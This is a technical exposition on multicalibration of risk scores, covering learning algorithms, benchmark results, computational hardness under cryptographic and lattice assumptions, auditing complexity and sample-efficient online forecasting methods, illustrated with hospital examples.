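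Regression helps with combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The group that has attributes 1, 3 and 4 but lacks attribute 2 has the membership function x₁(1 − x₂)x₃x₄, a polynomial of degree 4. With 100 attributes there are 4,087,976 products of at most four of them, and every one of the 62,739,600 groups that fix four attributes is a weighted sum of these products. One least-squares fit on the products therefore leaves residuals that are uncorrelated, in the sample, with membership in any of these groups, and it needs only about one coefficient for every 15 groups. The running time still grows like the fourth power of the number of attributes.

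A halfspace is the group of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold, such as patients with more than nine points on a checklist. Doctors use many rules of this kind. The halfspaces on 100 attributes have VC dimension only 101, but there are too many to list, and a halfspace is not a low-degree polynomial. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio (2008) showed in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* that low-degree polynomials approximate halfspaces well enough if the distribution of the attributes is well behaved. Their algorithm fits a polynomial of degree k to the labels by minimizing the average absolute error, which is a linear program with roughly n^k unknowns for n attributes. It then picks the best threshold for the fitted polynomial. The error rate of the resulting classifier is at most ε higher than that of the best halfspace.

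The running time is n^O(1/ε⁴) if the attributes are independent fair coin flips or the records are spread evenly over a sphere. For log-concave distributions, which include normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a convex region, the time is polynomial in n for each fixed ε. The polynomials need degree about 1/ε⁴ because the mean squared error of the best degree-k approximation to a halfspace shrinks only like 1/√k. The same method handles groups defined by an "or" of attributes under every distribution, in time about 2^√n up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is much less than 2^n but not polynomial.

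For multicalibration, ordinary least squares is enough. Let q be the polynomial of degree k closest to the labels in mean square, and suppose some halfspace has correlation ρ with the labels and is within ρ/2 of a degree-k polynomial s in root mean squared distance. If s is the closest such polynomial to the halfspace, then E[s²] ≤ 1 and s has a correlation of at least ρ/2 with the labels. The labels minus q are uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree k, so s also has a correlation of at least ρ/2 with q, which requires E[q²] ≥ ρ²/4. The correlation of q with the labels equals E[q²], so the regression is a weak learner with τ = ρ²/4. Values of q outside the range from −1 to 1 are not a problem, since the progress calculation uses only the average of q².

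The assumption about the distribution still holds after the reduction because patients outside the interval stay in the data with the label 0, so the learner always runs on the whole population. LSBoost, by contrast, runs each regression only on patients with one particular score, and their distribution may be irregular even if the population's is not.

Real patient records contain correlated attributes and rare diagnoses, so they may not resemble the coin flips or normal distribution that the result assumes. The exponent also depends on the accuracy. With ρ = 0.000025, as above, 1/ρ⁴ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, while a polynomial of degree 100 can already represent every function of 100 yes-or-no attributes, with 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. The result is polynomial in the number of attributes only for a fixed accuracy, and only low degrees are usable in practice.

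### Early experiments

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad benchmark of multicalibration algorithms. It used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups, such as "married, over 60". It compared uncorrected models with two multicalibration algorithms and with standard recalibration methods. The multicalibration algorithms were the 2018 correction loop and one by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023) that treats the problem as a game between two players. Isotonic regression, one of the standard methods, fits a single increasing function from old scores to new ones and ignores the groups. The study ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

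The table gives the largest calibration error in any group, for the best settings on held-out data. MEPS is a survey of medical expenditure, Civil Comments is a collection of online comments, and Amazon Polarity is a set of product reviews. DistilBERT is a language model, and ResNet-56 is a neural network trained on the reviews for the study.

| Data and model | Uncorrected | 2018 loop | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
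|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

Multicalibration algorithms helped models that were already badly calibrated, such as naive Bayes. On tabular data they helped neural networks little or not at all, except on a dataset of mortgage applications. On text and images, the 2018 loop improved the worst group in five of six cases, and the largest improvement was from 0.07 to 0.02, on images of tissue. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well, and it did better on the comment data. The 2018 loop also scored exactly 0.104 on MEPS for all six kinds of base model, probably because the best setting used all the training data for correction and none for training the model.

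Hansen and colleagues found both multicalibration algorithms sensitive to their settings, especially the 2018 loop. Trying all the settings for one model took one to two hours on 100,000 examples. On the mortgage data, the setting with the lowest group error held back 40% of the training data for correction, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. But the study used at most 20 groups, which the algorithms could check one by one, so it did not test whether a learning algorithm can search a large collection of groups.

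### Gradient-boosted trees at scale

Later systems use gradient-boosted decision trees to search for violated groups. The best known is MCGrad, which Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) developed at Meta. As mentioned earlier, it gives each round's learner, here an ensemble of trees, the previous round's prediction as an extra feature. The user doesn't specify any groups, because the training procedure decides which of the trees' leaves, meaning combinations of attributes and score, need correcting.

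MCGrad limits overfitting in two main ways. It stops as soon as another round would raise the loss on held-out data, and returns the original predictor if even the first round would do so. It also requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients in each leaf to be at least 20, where p is a patient's score. A leaf therefore needs about 80 patients if their scores are 0.5, but about 2,000 if their scores are 0.01. Without such a rule, a tree could isolate a few low-scoring patients, none of whom happened to fall ill, and push their scores towards zero.

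After each round, the residuals are uncorrelated with trees that use the old predictions, but multicalibration requires them to be uncorrelated with trees that use the new ones. The two conditions coincide only if the predictions stop changing. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that they do in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. Each round lowers the training loss in proportion to the square of the change in the predictions, and the loss cannot fall below zero. The smallest change among T rounds is therefore at most of order 1/√T, and so is the multicalibration error on the training data in that round, if each ensemble fits nearly as well as possible.

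Their guarantee for new data is much weaker. With p weak learners and n samples, the error is of order (p/n)^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors and constants, if the number of rounds grows like (n/p)^(1/3). An error of 0.1 would take on the order of a million samples per weak learner. The bound depends on p itself, whereas the bounds for listed groups depend on the logarithm of the number of groups. The theorem also assumes that the weak learners respond smoothly to the previous prediction, which trees with sharp splits do not. The paper does not claim that the exponent is the best possible. In its experiments on five regression datasets, test error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 records, and at about the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. It then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets.

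Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million records, starting from a logistic regression each time. Their error measure is the bias in the worst group and score range, divided by the size of bias that chance would produce there. The table shows the average reduction in this error relative to the uncorrected model, first over a large set of automatically generated groups and then over fewer than 15 groups specified in advance. The last column shows the time per prediction with 1,000 groups, for models trained on about a million census records.

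| Method | Generated groups | Specified groups | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | about 20 μs |
| One ensemble of depth-two trees (Jin and colleagues) | 11.9% | 51% | 1,292 μs |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% | not measured |
| 2018 loop | 1.4% | 36% | 5,019 μs |

MCGrad's running time does not grow with the number of groups because it does not take the groups as input. Using several rounds matters, since with only one the error more than doubled on six of the datasets, and on a census dataset of 1.7 million records the best number of rounds was 35. On specified groups, MCGrad's advantage over the tree method of Jin and colleagues is small. It had the lowest error on only 5 of the 11 datasets, although the other two multicalibration methods did receive the groups as input.

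These gains look much larger than those in the 2024 study, partly because the tests differ. The error measure increases with the strength of the evidence for a bias, so the same bias scores twice as high on four times as much data. A logistic regression also misses interactions that trees can find, so some of the improvement may come from adding a better model, as MCGrad's 10.4% reduction in average logistic loss suggests.

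Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with models already in use at Meta, where MCGrad makes over a million predictions per second. On one platform, they ran randomized online tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method with two parameters. MCGrad was significantly better on 24, and the platform switched to the new versions. On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad. It improved logistic loss for 88.7% of 120 models and, in a later round, for 80.3% of 65 models. For one model in ten in the later round, a measure of how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones fell by at least 4.85%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the declines to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. They also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse when the population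 changes after training, since the held-out data then no longer represents the people the model is scoring.

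## Collections for which no polynomial-time algorithm is expected

Fast learners exist for age intervals, for short combinations of attributes and, on well-behaved populations, for halfspaces. For richer collections, multicalibration still requires solving the learning problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that any algorithm that produces multicalibrated predictors for C also yields a weak agnostic learner for C, so multicalibration is hard whenever weak agnostic learning is.

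### From a multicalibrated score to a learner

Give each patient a label y, which is +1 for ill and −1 for well. Write each group S as a function c_S with values ±1, as before, and suppose that some group in C has a correlation E[c_S(X)y] above ρ. With a multicalibration algorithm at hand, weak learning takes three steps:

1. Test the constant functions +1 and −1 on a sample, and return one of them if it correlates noticeably with the labels.
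2. Otherwise, run the multicalibration algorithm with the labels as outcomes and the whole population added to C.
3. Return +1 for every patient with a predicted probability above 1/2, and −1 for the rest.

The constant functions handle groups smaller than γ, which the 2018 definition does not cover. For such a group, c_S differs from the constant −1 on less than a fraction γ of the patients, so the constant −1 has a correlation of at least ρ − 2γ with the labels. The constant functions also handle unbalanced labels. Once step 1 has failed, the average label is at most ρ/2 in absolute value. Since E[c_S y] = 2E[**1**_S y] − E[y], the labels inside S then satisfy E[**1**_S y] ≥ ρ/4.

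Now put the predictions on the same scale as the labels by writing u = 2p − 1. The sign of u correlates with the labels because

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(u)\,y]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}|u|\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S|u|]\;\ge\;\big|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S u]\big|\;\approx\;\big|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_S y]\big|\;\ge\;\rho/4.$$

The first approximation holds because the predictor is calibrated on the whole population. Patients with prediction u have an average label close to u, and multiplying that average by the sign of u gives a value close to |u|. The second holds because the predictor is accurate on S. The two approximations introduce a total error of at most 4α, so the reduction gives a (ρ, τ)-weak agnostic learner for every τ up to the smaller of ρ − 2γ and ρ/4 − 4α. For ρ = 0.2, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, τ can be as large as 0.01.

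In the four-cell example, the multicalibrated scores were 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, so u is −0.8, 0, −0.4 and 0.8. The sign of u has a correlation of (0.8 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.5 with the labels. Group A's correlation is also 0.5, and group B's is 0.3.

Agnostic boosting can amplify even a small correlation, such as 0.01. Kalai and Kanade (2009) and Feldman (2010) showed that repeated calls to a weak learner produce a function whose correlation falls short of the best group's by little more than ρ. Therefore, if ordinary agnostic learning of C is hard, then weak learning for small ρ is also hard, and so is multicalibration.

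### Groups defined by a secret key

The problem is extremely hard for some collections. A pseudorandom function is a program with a secret key of k bits. Anyone with the key can run it quickly, but its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without it. Let each key define the group of patients for whom the program outputs 1, so that C has 2^k groups.

Suppose that exactly the members of one key's group fall ill. By the reduction, a multicalibrated predictor gives a function that correlates with the outcomes of new patients. No function could do that if the outcomes were random coin tosses. Running the multicalibration algorithm and testing the result on new patients would therefore break the pseudorandom function, meaning it would distinguish the function from random tosses. If breaking it takes time 2^(tk) for some constant t > 0, multicalibration takes time about |C|^t. Hébert-Johnson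 and colleagues state this bound as a consequence of cryptographic assumptions. The weaker and more common assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm breaks the function, rules out only multicalibration in time polynomial in k.

The hospital's only difficulty is finding the key. With 128-bit keys, C has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ groups, but its VC dimension is at most 128, and about 74,000 patients are enough to check a fixed predictor for multiaccuracy to within 0.05 on all the groups. The program with the right key is small and predicts every outcome perfectly.

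### Halfspaces and combinations of attributes

Halfspaces are a more natural collection than pseudorandom groups, and doctors use them. Polynomial regression learns halfspaces when the attributes follow a well-behaved distribution. For arbitrary distributions, there are two kinds of hardness results, which differ in what the learner may return.

Guruswami and Raghavendra (2006) proved in *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise* that finding a halfspace that classifies 51% of the examples correctly is NP-hard, even if some halfspace classifies 99% correctly. The same is true for any constants below 100% and above 50%. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most researchers think is impossible. Feldman, Guruswami, Raghavendra and Wu (2009) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces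 Is Hard* that the problem is still NP-hard when the classifier that is 99% correct is a group that fixes any number of attributes. Both results are for learners that must return a halfspace.

Unless P = NP, these theorems rule out a polynomial-time ERM oracle for halfspaces on arbitrary data, because an ERM oracle has to return a group in C. They do not rule out polynomial-time multicalibration, because a weak agnostic learner may return any function, and the sign of a multicalibrated predictor, which stores thousands of corrections, is generally not a halfspace. An NP-hardness proof probably cannot rule it out either. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008) showed that the usual kinds of reduction cannot base the hardness of learning with unrestricted outputs on P ≠ NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

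Results for unrestricted outputs therefore rest on stronger assumptions. Daniely (2016), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, assumed that no fast algorithm can certify that a random system of XOR constraints has no near-solution. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016) concluded from a similar assumption about random logical formulas that agnostically learning combinations of attributes is hard. Both assumptions concern random instances, and there is less evidence for them than for worst-case assumptions.

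Tiegel (2022) replaced them with a worst-case assumption in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest non-zero vector to within a polynomial factor for every lattice. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner for halfspaces can do noticeably better than guessing, whatever kind of function it returns. This holds even when the error rate of the best halfspace shrinks to zero as the number of attributes grows. By the converse reduction, multicalibration on halfspaces then has no polynomial-time algorithm either.

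Tiegel also studied normally distributed attributes, where polynomial regression works. With n attributes, coming within ε of the best halfspace takes at least about n^(1/ε^(2−β)) time for every β > 0, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Polynomial regression's dependence on ε is therefore largely unavoidable.

Parities are a simpler example. A parity group consists of the patients who have an odd number of the attributes on some list. With 100 attributes there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and the VC dimension is 100. If one parity predicts every outcome exactly, Gaussian elimination finds it in polynomial time. If the outcomes contain random errors at a small constant rate, the best known general method, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), takes time 2^O(n/log n) with n attributes. Cryptographers use the difficulty of this problem as an assumption.

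### The assumptions in late 2026

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems, so the NP-hardness results are unaffected.

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026) concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the US post-quantum standards, but expects the attack to improve. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes cryptography faster. Tiegel's assumption is about general lattices, and an algorithm that exploits the symmetry does not solve the general problem, so the hardness of halfspaces is unaffected. However, a fast quantum algorithm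 for general lattices would remove much of the evidence that halfspaces are hard even for learners on ordinary computers, because one of the standard reductions from worst-case lattice problems to learning problems (Regev, 2005) uses a quantum computer.

Pseudorandom functions exist if any one-way function exists, meaning a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use but did not name the algorithms. Breaking particular algorithms does not show that one-way functions do not exist, so the |C|^t bound still stands as a statement about some collections, although a collection built from a broken algorithm would no longer be an example.

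The Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, states that a certain constraint problem is NP-hard even to solve approximately. OpenAI released a proof on October 6, with a version for the proof checker Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu, 2011) studies groups made up of everyone for whom a fixed-degree polynomial in the attributes is positive. Assuming the conjecture, it shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a group that classifies 51% of the examples correctly, even when another such group classifies 99% correctly. With the conjecture proved, this result now follows from P ≠ NP alone. It covers only learners that must return a group of the same kind, so it does not directly apply to multicalibration.

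The theorems on halfspaces and combinations of attributes do not depend on the conjecture, because Feldman and colleagues reduce from a constraint problem known to be NP-hard.

### Whether multiaccuracy is as hard

A weak agnostic learner is enough for multiaccuracy, because each round of the algorithm only has to find a group whose average prediction is wrong. The converse is harder to establish. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a multiaccurate predictor can contain no usable information about the outcomes, even when some group predicts them well.

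In a hospital version of the construction, patients have several yes-or-no attributes, and all combinations are equally common. C contains every group definable without attribute 3. A patient falls ill if at least two of attributes 1, 2 and 3 are present. The predictor's only mistake is to treat attribute 3 as present when it is absent and absent when it is present.

| Attributes 1 and 2 | Attribute 3 | Outcome | Prediction |
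|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | Either | Ill | 1 |
| Neither present | Either | Well | 0 |
| One present | Present | Ill | 0 |
| One present | Absent | Well | 1 |

Each row holds a quarter of the patients. In every group in C, half the members have attribute 3, so the errors in the last two rows cancel and the predictor is exactly multiaccurate. But exactly half the patients with each prediction, 0 or 1, are ill, so no rule based only on the prediction can do better than guessing. Membership in the group "attribute 1 is present" classifies 75% of the patients correctly, a correlation of 1/2.

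If pseudorandom functions exist, Casacuberta and colleagues can build a similar predictor for any reasonable C. On the scale from −1 to 1, let the truth be the average of a function f in C and a pseudorandom function g, and let the prediction be the average of f and −g. The truth minus the prediction is g, which has almost no correlation with any group in C, so the predictor is multiaccurate. The truth has a correlation of about 1/2 with f but none with the prediction.

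The converse reduction therefore fails for multiaccuracy, at least when the learner only post-processes a single predictor. The theorem does not rule out a reduction that runs the multiaccuracy algorithm many times on altered labels.

Above a correlation of 1/2 the picture changes. Suppose that some c in C, with values ±1, has correlation α with the labels and that the multiaccuracy error is at most τ. Then

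$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(2p^*-1)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(p^*+p-1)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(p^*-p)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big|p^*+p-1\big|+\tau.$$

For any probabilities p\* and p, |p\* + p − 1| is at most p\*p + (1 − p\*)(1 − p), the chance that a simulated outcome, drawn with the predicted probability, matches the real one. If that chance is high, the predictions must correlate with the outcomes. The function 2p − 1 has correlation at least 2α − 1 − 2τ. This bound is positive when α is above 1/2 + τ, and it is zero when τ = 0 and α = 1/2, as in the table.

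This weaker form of learning is enough to extend the main hardness results to multiaccuracy. In the example with secret keys, one group matches the outcomes exactly, so α = 1 and a multiaccurate predictor would break the pseudorandom function. Tiegel's theorem covers halfspaces that err on a vanishing fraction of examples, so α is close to 1 there too, and a multiaccuracy error of 0.1 would give a correlation of nearly 0.8. Under the theorem's lattice assumption, no polynomial-time learner can achieve a noticeable correlation, so multiaccuracy, like multicalibration, is intractable for halfspaces over arbitrary populations.

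Multiaccuracy may be easier for collections that one can learn from strong correlations but not from weak ones. Casacuberta and colleagues show that such collections exist if pseudorandom functions do. They divide the population into two parts. On the first, each group encodes a secret key in an error-correcting code, and on the second, it equals the pseudorandom function with that key. If the labels are clean enough, a learner can decode the key from the first part and then predict everything in the second. If noise erases the first part, the learner must predict the pseudorandom function without the key. Adjusting the sizes of the parts places the threshold at any correlation α between 0 and 1. A learner that works above α cannot, on its own, give a multiaccuracy error below about α/2. For such a collection, a hospital might meet a loose accuracy target quickly but have no feasible way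 to meet a slightly stricter one.

Requiring calibration on the population as a whole restores the full strength of the reduction. The chain of inequalities for the sign of u used only two facts, that the predictor is calibrated overall and that its average is right on S, so it does not need calibration inside S. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are both at most τ, the correlation of the sign of 2p − 1 is within 4τ of that of the best group in C, without the factor-of-4 loss in the 2018 theorem. In the table, a calibrated predictor cannot keep its confident scores for patients with exactly one of attributes 1 and 2. A score of 1/2 for all of them is both calibrated and multiaccurate, and the sign then recovers the full correlation of 1/2. Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore as hard as agnostic learning for every collection.

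### Checking a predictor

A regulator who audits a finished score has to decide whether it treats some group unfairly, but does not have to learn a score. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) studied auditing in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their fairness conditions compare a group's rate of positive decisions, or of false positives, with the rate in the whole population, and weight the difference by the size of the group. They proved that auditing for these conditions is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the collection of groups.

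If D(X) is the decision, the weighted difference in positive rates for a group g is |E[g(X)(D(X) − E[D])]|. Finding a group where this is large is a classification problem with D − E[D] as the labels. Conversely, we can treat the labels in any learning problem as a classifier's decisions and ask the auditor for a group that the classifier treats differently, and that group will correlate with the labels. Auditing is therefore hard for halfspaces but easy whenever a fast learner exists.

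Okoroafor proved in October 2026 that for some collections with a linear-time ERM oracle, estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard. More exactly, because the estimator may use random samples, a polynomial-time estimator would put every NP problem in BPP, the class of problems with fast randomized algorithms. The problem is hard because of the absolute values in the error, which make a group's error the largest of 2^m signed sums when the predictor has m scores. The ERM oracle finds the best group for given signs, but estimating the error requires choosing the signs and the group together.

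The proof encodes MAX-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Okoroafor's construction uses three kinds of patient for every link, but a simplified one with two shows the idea:

1. Give each node its own score between 0 and 1/2, and let every patient's true rate be 0.5 above the score.
2. For each link, create two equally common kinds of patient, one with the score of each end.
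3. Let C contain every function that gives +1 to one kind and −1 to the other at each link.

An ERM oracle for this collection only needs to compare two weights at each link, which takes a single pass. Choosing a sign for each score places each node on one of two sides. The contributions of a link's two kinds of patient cancel if its ends are on the same side and add if they are on different sides. When they add, the best function in C takes the sign that makes the link's total positive. With L links, the multicalibration error therefore equals the largest number of links that any division of the nodes cuts, divided by 2L. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three links, so the error is 2/6 = 1/3.

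Estimating the error is thus as hard as estimating the largest cut. Håstad, building on work by Trevisan and others, had shown that approximating the cut to within a factor better than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell lowered this factor to about 0.878, which the best known algorithm achieves. With the October proof, the 0.878 bound assumes only P ≠ NP. Okoroafor's theorem did not need that proof.

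None of this contradicts the equivalence of Kearns and colleagues, for two reasons. Their fairness conditions involve a single sum for each group, so there are no signs to choose. Their equivalence also tolerates polynomial losses, so an auditor must find some violated group when a clearly violated one exists, but need not measure the worst violation accurately. Multicalibration has easy tests of that kind. Finding the worst group at each score separately takes 2m oracle calls and gives the swap error as the total, which is at least the ordinary error and at most m times as large. Okoroafor also gives a fixed list of fewer than 4m sign patterns that estimates the ordinary error to within a factor of √m, up to sampling error.

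For a regulator, the difference depends on the number of scores. With ten scores, there are 1,024 sign patterns, and a computer can try them all. With 50, there are about 10¹⁵, and trying them all may be impractical. The regulator can then still certify a predictor whose swap error is small, but if the swap error is moderate, it may be unable to tell whether the ordinary error is, for example, 0.02 or 0.1.

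For the collections in the proof, building a multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring the error of a given predictor exactly. A hospital that trains its own score can choose any predictor, so an ERM oracle is enough to construct one whose error is provably below ε. The hospital doesn't have to solve the estimation problem for an arbitrary predictor.

### How small a predictor can be

Lower limits apply to predictor size as well as running time. The correction loop for multiaccuracy with averaged error ε stores at most 1/ε² groups. Dwork and colleagues showed that a more compact predictor is essentially impossible if it uses the groups as black boxes.

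The argument comes from cryptography, where an attacker may learn a few bits about a secret. If a simple program can produce fake bits that no test in a given family can distinguish from the real ones, the leak doesn't help an attacker limited to those tests. Cryptographers call this program a leakage simulator. If we replace the secret with a patient's record and the leaked bits with the outcome, a simulator is exactly a multiaccurate predictor. So a 2018 lower bound for leakage simulators by Chen, Chung and Liao implies that, with ℓ possible outcomes, some multiaccurate predictors need on the order of ℓ/ε² calls to the group tests. Since multicalibration is stronger, the same bound applies to it.

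An example shows where the 1/ε² for two outcomes comes from. Let N groups, with N odd, each contain half the patients, independently, and let a patient fall ill if more than half of the groups contain them. With members counted as +1 and others as −1, each group's average product with the outcome is about 0.4/√N. If a predictor never tests membership in some group, its predictions are uncorrelated with that group, so its multiaccuracy error is at least 0.4/√N. For ε = 0.05 and N = 63, this error is just above ε, so the predictor has to use all 63 groups. The correction loop needs at most 1/ε² = 400 groups.

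The bound covers only predictors that treat the groups as black boxes and, when scoring a patient, test only that patient's record. A predictor that examined the code of the group tests, or ran them on altered records, might be smaller. Dwork and colleagues note that every algorithm in the literature satisfies both restrictions. For multicalibration, the bound is still far below the O(1/(α⁴γ)) group tests of the 2018 predictor, even after allowing for the difference between the averaged and conditional errors.

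## The fewest samples multicalibration needs when groups can be listed

When a hospital can go through a list of all its groups, the hardness results in the previous section are not an obstacle, and the main limit is the number of labelled patients. In the averaged measure, the 2018 correction loop needs on the order of ε^−7 labelled patients, so halving ε multiplies the number by 128. By 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent from 7 to 3 and proved that it cannot go any lower. The improvement comes from treating multicalibration as a game in which the hospital commits to each forecast before it sees the patient's outcome.

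### A game between a forecaster and an auditor

The players are a forecaster, who gives each patient a score, and an auditor, who looks for a group in which the scores are wrong. The auditor chooses a group and, for each possible score, bets that the score is too high or too low in that group. These bets are the plus and minus signs that, as before, replace the absolute values in the multicalibration error:

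$$\mathrm{MC}(q)=\max_{g\in C}\;\max_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[g(X)\sum_v \sigma_v\,q_X(v)\,(v-Y)\Big].$$

Here q_X(v) is the probability that a patient with record X receives the score v, and σ_v is +1 for a bet that v is too high and −1 for a bet that it is too low. A test is a pair (g, σ). With m possible scores there are N = |C|·2^m tests, and the multicalibration error is at most ε if no test has an expected value above ε.

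Suppose n patients arrive one at a time. After each outcome, every test gains the quantity inside the expectation, which is between −1 and 1. The auditor gives each test a weight proportional to e^(ηG), where G is the test's total gain so far and η is a small step size. This method, called exponential weights, shifts weight towards the tests that have exposed the most bias.

To see what it guarantees, let W be the sum of e^(ηG) over all tests. W starts at N, and each patient multiplies it by at most e^(ηa + η²/2), where a is the weighted average of the tests' gains from that patient. At the end, W is at least e^(ηG) for the test with the largest total. Taking logarithms gives

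$$\max_{(g,\sigma)} G\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}a_t+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{2}.$$

With η = √(2 ln N / n), the last two terms add up to √(2n ln N). The forecaster therefore only has to keep the weighted average gain small for each patient.

The forecaster knows the weights and the patient's record x but not the outcome. For each score v, let c(v) be the weighted average of g(x)σ_v over all tests. Roughly, a positive c(v) means that v has been too high for earlier patients in this patient's groups. A forecast that uses v with probability q(v) has a weighted average gain of Σ q(v)c(v)(v − Y). On the grid 1/(2m), 3/(2m), and so on up to 1 − 1/(2m), some forecast always keeps this gain to at most 1/(2m), whatever the outcome:

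- If c is not negative at the lowest score, use the lowest score, which exceeds the outcome by at most 1/(2m).
- If c is not positive at the highest score, use the highest score, which falls short of the outcome by at most 1/(2m).
- Otherwise c changes sign from negative to positive between two neighbouring scores v and v′. Use v with probability c(v′)/(c(v′) + |c(v)|) and v′ the rest of the time.

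In the last case, the outcome Y cancels out. Suppose c(0.25) = −0.6 and c(0.35) = 0.2. The forecaster then predicts 0.25 with probability 1/4 and 0.35 with probability 3/4, and the weighted average gain is −0.15(0.25 − Y) + 0.15(0.35 − Y) = 0.015, whether or not the patient falls ill.

After n patients, the average gain of every test is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\ln|C|+m\ln 2)}{n}}.$$

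A finer grid shrinks the first term but increases the second. Both terms are of order ε when m is of order 1/ε and n is of order (1/ε + log|C|)/ε².

### From forecasts to a predictor

This bound concerns patients whose outcomes the hospital has already seen. Before patient t arrives, the forecaster's current weights define a rule q_t that assigns a distribution over scores to every possible record. The hospital keeps these rules. After n patients, it scores a new patient by picking one of the n rules at random and drawing a score from the distribution that rule assigns to the patient's record. This is called the online-to-batch conversion.

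Patient t was not used to build rule t, so each test's gain from patient t is an unbiased estimate of the test's expected gain under that rule. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to sequences in which each term may depend on earlier ones. It shows that, with 95% confidence, no test's expected gain under the averaged predictor exceeds its observed average by more than √(8(ln N + ln 20)/n). The 2018 loop needed differential privacy because it reused the same patients for many queries, each depending on earlier answers. This method does not need it because each rule is evaluated on a single patient who was not used to build it.

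The hospital has to pick a rule separately for each patient. If it used one rule for everyone, the guarantee would fail, because a single rule can have large calibration errors that cancel only over the whole sequence.

With 63 million groups and 20 scores, the two bounds together imply that about 110,000 labelled patients are enough for an error of at most 0.1. The earlier formula gives about 17,300 for multiaccuracy, so calibration within every group needs about six times as much data here.

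### How the method developed

Gupta, Jung, Noarov, Pai and Roth (2022) gave the first algorithm of this kind and the conversion to a randomized predictor. Their auditor bets on one group and one score at a time. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, showed that this algorithm and the correction loops are instances of the same game and differ only in how the players choose their moves. A player can either use a learning algorithm that reacts to past rounds or make the best possible move against the other player's current one.

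| Forecaster | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from past rounds | Learns from past rounds | Randomized predictor that averages all rounds |
| Learns from past rounds | Finds the worst violation in each round | Deterministic predictor from a single round |
| Makes the best forecast against the auditor's weights | Learns from past rounds | Forecasts for patients who arrive in any order |

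The 2018 loop belongs in the middle row, with gradient descent as the forecaster's learning algorithm. If the forecaster learns well and the auditor always finds the worst violation, the violation must be small in at least one round. The hospital can find that round by testing every rule on a few more patients. This yields a deterministic predictor but takes more data, because the auditor must search accurately in every round.

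Haghtalab and colleagues compared six combinations of learner and auditor on census data, predicting income for 130 groups with ten score intervals and about 24,000 training records. They measured the largest bias in any pair of group and score interval on held-out data. For the deterministic rule from the final round, gradient descent against a best-responding auditor had the largest bias, 0.083. Three other learning methods against the same auditor had biases between 0.047 and 0.064. The two combinations in which the auditor also learns had biases of 0.027 and 0.030, although the theory for them covers only the average over rounds. The researchers suggest that the auditor's gradual changes may limit overfitting by acting as regularization.

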